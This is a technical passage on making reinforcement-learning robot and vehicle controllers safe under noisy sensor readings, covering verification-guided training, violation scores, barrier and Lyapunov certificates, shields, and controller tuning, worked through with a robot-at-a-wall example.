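VESPA assumes that the policy observes the exact state. With noisy observations, the training episodes must reproduce the observation errors as well as the states. In the wall example, one counterexample is a true distance of 0.406 metres read as 0.606 metres. If training restarts the robot at 0.406 metres with an accurate reading, the robot stands still and learns nothing.

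Engineers can also make a policy easier to verify from the start, as Wu and colleagues did by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines design for verification with k-induction, which proves that the first k steps are safe and that any k safe steps in a row lead to another safe step. K-induction can succeed where a one-step argument fails because it excludes dangerous states that the machine could never reach after k safe steps.

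### Verification results as a training cost

A training signal that counts only dangerous steps gives the policy no information about near misses. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces this signal with a violation score, the share of nearby states in which the policy would choose an unsafe action.

When the robot collides, their program draws a box around its state and records the action that caused the collision. If the robot enters this box again, the program samples random states from the box, runs the policy on each, and calculates the fraction in which the policy chooses the recorded action. It then subtracts this fraction from the reward. Calculating the fraction exactly would take too long to repeat throughout training, so they use a formal verifier only on the finished policy.

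The same idea works for sensor errors. In the earlier example with a speed limit of 0.98 metres per step, the robot at the wall keeps to the limit when its reading is accurate, so an ordinary cost would be zero. The violation score would be 0.35, because 35% of the possible readings make the robot exceed the limit. In the method of Marchesini and colleagues, however, the size of the box depends on properties such as the robot's size and speed, not on a noise bound.

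A robot that often collides also collects many overlapping boxes. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) combines boxes that describe similar collisions. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilistic guarantees for the sampled score. The paper reports that policies trained with this score encountered fewer unsafe states and performed better than existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in real-world robot navigation.

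The method can draw a box only after a collision, unless an engineer defines the danger in advance. Each automatically drawn box forbids only one action, so a policy could learn to avoid driving forward into one obstacle by turning and hitting another.

### Using a model checker to guide a search

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) use verification to decide where to look for failures. They cluster the states from recorded runs and estimate how often the policy moves from one cluster to another. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching the goal without entering a high-risk cluster. A search starts from the riskiest recorded states and moves towards states that the recordings barely cover, identified by disagreement among five networks.

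With a budget of 100 episodes, this search flagged 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task. Storm alone found between 5 and 11 in each environment. In a third task, insulin dosing, an older search method called DRLFuzz flagged the most, with 100. In the searches, a "violation" means that a learned critic predicted a risk above a threshold, not that a collision occurred.

Storm's results also apply to the clusters and not directly to the policy. In the maze, a cluster's assigned action matched the policy's own action in only 51% of cases. The model can therefore omit real failures and include ones the policy would never produce. When Le and colleagues added a second policy to take over in high-risk states, Storm found no violations, but the search still flagged 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task.

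### Does training on a check spoil it?

If engineers train a policy on the check they later use to judge it, the policy might learn to pass without becoming safer. A sound proof rules this out because it covers every case within its assumptions, however they obtained the policy.

A sampled score offers no such protection. Suppose engineers train 100 policies, each of which would pass a one-step check at 95% of all states. They test every policy at 100 random states and keep the best. The winner has a 98% chance of scoring at least 99%, even though it is no safer than the others. Its expected score on fresh test states would still be 95%. The safety rate in the VIA study would have the same problem if engineers used it to select or train policies, so they would need to hold out some test runs.

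A policy can satisfy the safety property by doing less, or even by never moving. If engineers retrain a policy until a verifier returns "safe", the policy may also pass because of a bug in the verifier. An independent proof checker protects against such bugs. Engineers also have to remeasure the noise bound after retraining, because the new policy visits different states.

### Certificates trained with the policy

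A certificate is a function that turns a question about a whole run into a condition on single steps. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that the machine approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the noise-free robot at the wall, the distance from the 0.5-metre stopping point is a Lyapunov function if the robot starts beyond that point, since the distance halves at every step from 2.5 metres or less. With noisy readings, the distance is certain to fall only until the robot is within ε of the stopping point.

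A barrier function shows that the machine stays out of danger. It is zero or positive at every state the proof treats as safe, negative at every unsafe state, and never becomes negative from a safe state. For the robot, the obvious choice is its margin to the collision line, h(x) = x − 0.4. If ε is 0.1 and the reading is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, the next distance is at least 0.5(x + 0.4), which gives

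h(x′) ≥ 0.5·h(x).

The same inequality holds for all other readings, so each step uses at most half the remaining margin and the robot never collides.

For more complicated machines, a second neural network can learn the certificate. Training adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the condition at sampled states, but the condition may still fail between samples. With ε = 0.2, the barrier function above is invalid because some errors take the robot from a safe distance below 0.5 metres to a collision. These cases make up only 0.13% of all combinations of error and distance for distances between 0.4 and 10 metres, so a thousand random samples would have a 27% chance of missing them all.

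A learned certificate proves nothing until a verifier has checked its condition at every state and for every permitted error. If the verifier finds a violation, training can continue with that state added to the samples. This is the same loop as before, but each check covers only one step, so over-approximations don't build up over a run. However, the verifier has to analyse the controller and certificate networks together with the equations of motion.

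### Shields and backup controllers

The speed filter described earlier is a simple shield. It checks each command before it reaches the motor and replaces any that could be dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reinforcement learning agent has to take unsafe actions, especially while it explores, so a shield can be useful during training as well as afterwards.

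Unlike the robot at the wall, most machines can't stop instantly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes known equations of motion and uses a shield that can override the learned controller with a backup. The shield must switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. It travels one metre between decisions, which it makes every tenth of a second, and its distance reading may be one metre too long. The shield must therefore brake whenever the reading is below 12 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop, so a shield designed for dry roads would brake too late.

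Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) note that running a shield alongside the policy takes significant computation. Verification can show where the shield is unnecessary. With ε = 0.2, the robot at the wall passes the one-step check at every distance of at least 0.5 metres. A reading of at least 0.7 metres guarantees that distance, so the shield needs to run only on shorter readings.

### Barrier functions with noisy measurements

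A barrier function can also act as a shield. At every step, the controller picks the command closest to the policy's choice among those that satisfy the barrier condition. In the wall example, allowing the robot to use half its margin gives a speed limit of 0.5(x − 0.4).

The robot doesn't know x, however. Lin and colleagues describe measurement-robust barrier functions, which require the condition to hold for every state consistent with the measurement and its error bound. For the robot, the shortest such distance is y − ε, so the speed limit becomes

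u ≤ 0.5(y − ε − 0.4),

or zero if that is negative. With ε = 0.1, this is exactly the policy's own speed for readings between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, so the shield never changes it. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.5(y − 0.6), the same as the speed after moving the bend to 0.6 metres.

If the error bound is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Suppose a drone can't stop and is flying towards a pillar 1 metre wide. It can move up to 1 metre sideways before it reaches the pillar. Its sensor shows the pillar straight ahead, but the reading may be wrong by up to 0.6 metres in either direction. If the drone is 0.6 metres to the left of the pillar's centre and moves a full metre to the right, it ends up 0.4 metres to the right of the centre and hits the pillar. Moving left can fail in the same way. Each possible position has a safe manoeuvre, but no single manoeuvre is safe for all of them.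 With an error of at most 0.5 metres, a full move to either side would work.

According to Lin and colleagues, newer robust barrier functions don't need a fixed error bound in advance, and an adaptive version reduces both excessive caution and cases with no permitted command. They say that finding a suitable barrier and ensuring that a permitted command exists everywhere are still key challenges. An engineer could avoid the drone's problem by making the shield act earlier or by improving the sensor before the drone gets close to the pillar.

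### Choosing settings and switching on the lights

Lin and colleagues used verification results to redesign the controller of their taxiing aircraft. The steering command is

u = tan(a·p + b·θ),

where p and θ are the estimated distance from the centreline and the estimated heading error. The original settings, which failed at 99.7% coverage of the observed errors, were a = −0.013 and b = −0.44.

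A short calculation shows how the settings affect the danger. If the errors e_p and e_θ stay constant, the aircraft settles on a path parallel to the centreline at a distance of

−e_p − (b/a)·e_θ.

The ratio b/a is about 34 metres per radian, so a constant heading error of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) moves the aircraft 3.4 metres off the centreline. Increasing the size of a would reduce this offset but make the aircraft more likely to overshoot.

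Lin and colleagues calculated the worst-case safety margin at the starting state for many combinations of a and b, and found settings that stayed safe at 99.7% coverage. They also examined two unsafe controllers. One reacted too strongly to the estimated distance and steered off the runway when that estimate was wrong. The other reacted too strongly to the estimated heading, so the aircraft appeared aligned with the centreline while it drifted away. Each calculation took at most two seconds, so an engineer could test 400 combinations in under 15 minutes. The calculations are this fast because the steering formula is simple. A neural network would need new output bounds for every version.

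Lin and colleagues left the rover's controller unchanged and improved its observations by switching on the headlights just before the growing errors could become dangerous. With this rule, the rover stayed safe in simulations that began from states where worst-case errors had previously caused collisions.

The robot at the wall could use a simpler rule and recalibrate every five steps. If its error is zero after calibration and grows by at most 2 centimetres per step, the error stays within 0.1 metres for those five steps. The rover's rule saves more energy because it allows larger errors far from obstacles. Both rules fail if the error grows faster than assumed or if the correction doesn't fully remove it.

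### Comparing the three layers of protection

The table compares constrained training, verification before deployment, and protection while the machine runs.

| | Constrained training | Verification before deployment | Run-time protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Service conditions resemble training | The noise bound, model of motion and starting region are right | The noise bound and the machine's physical limits are right, and a safe command always exists |
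| Guarantees | At best, a limit on average or tail cost | No unsafe state within the time and region covered | No unsafe state, whatever the network outputs |
| Costs | Some reward and extra training | Computation before deployment, with no answer for many large networks | Computation at every step, and unnecessary interventions |
| Wall example | Zero cost with accurate readings, but a collision is possible if ε > 0.1 | A proof for ε up to 0.1 | No collision with a filter for ε = 0.2, but the robot stops at 0.6 m when readings are accurate |

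Run-time protection is guaranteed only if engineers have proved the shield correct. The backup in the study by Le and colleagues relied on a learned critic and reduced flagged violations by only about a third.

For a network too large to verify, a proved shield is more practical because its guarantee doesn't depend on the network. A small policy that passes verification can run without a shield under the verified conditions, which avoids the shield's interventions. Constrained training helps in both cases because a policy that already avoids danger will trigger a shield less often and is less likely to fail verification for an obvious reason.

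Using all three layers doesn't help if they all depend on the same faulty sensor. If the robot's sensor fails near the wall and reports 10 metres, the filter for ε = 0.2 allows a speed of up to 9.4 metres per step, so it doesn't slow the robot down. A shield with its own distance sensor could still stop the robot.
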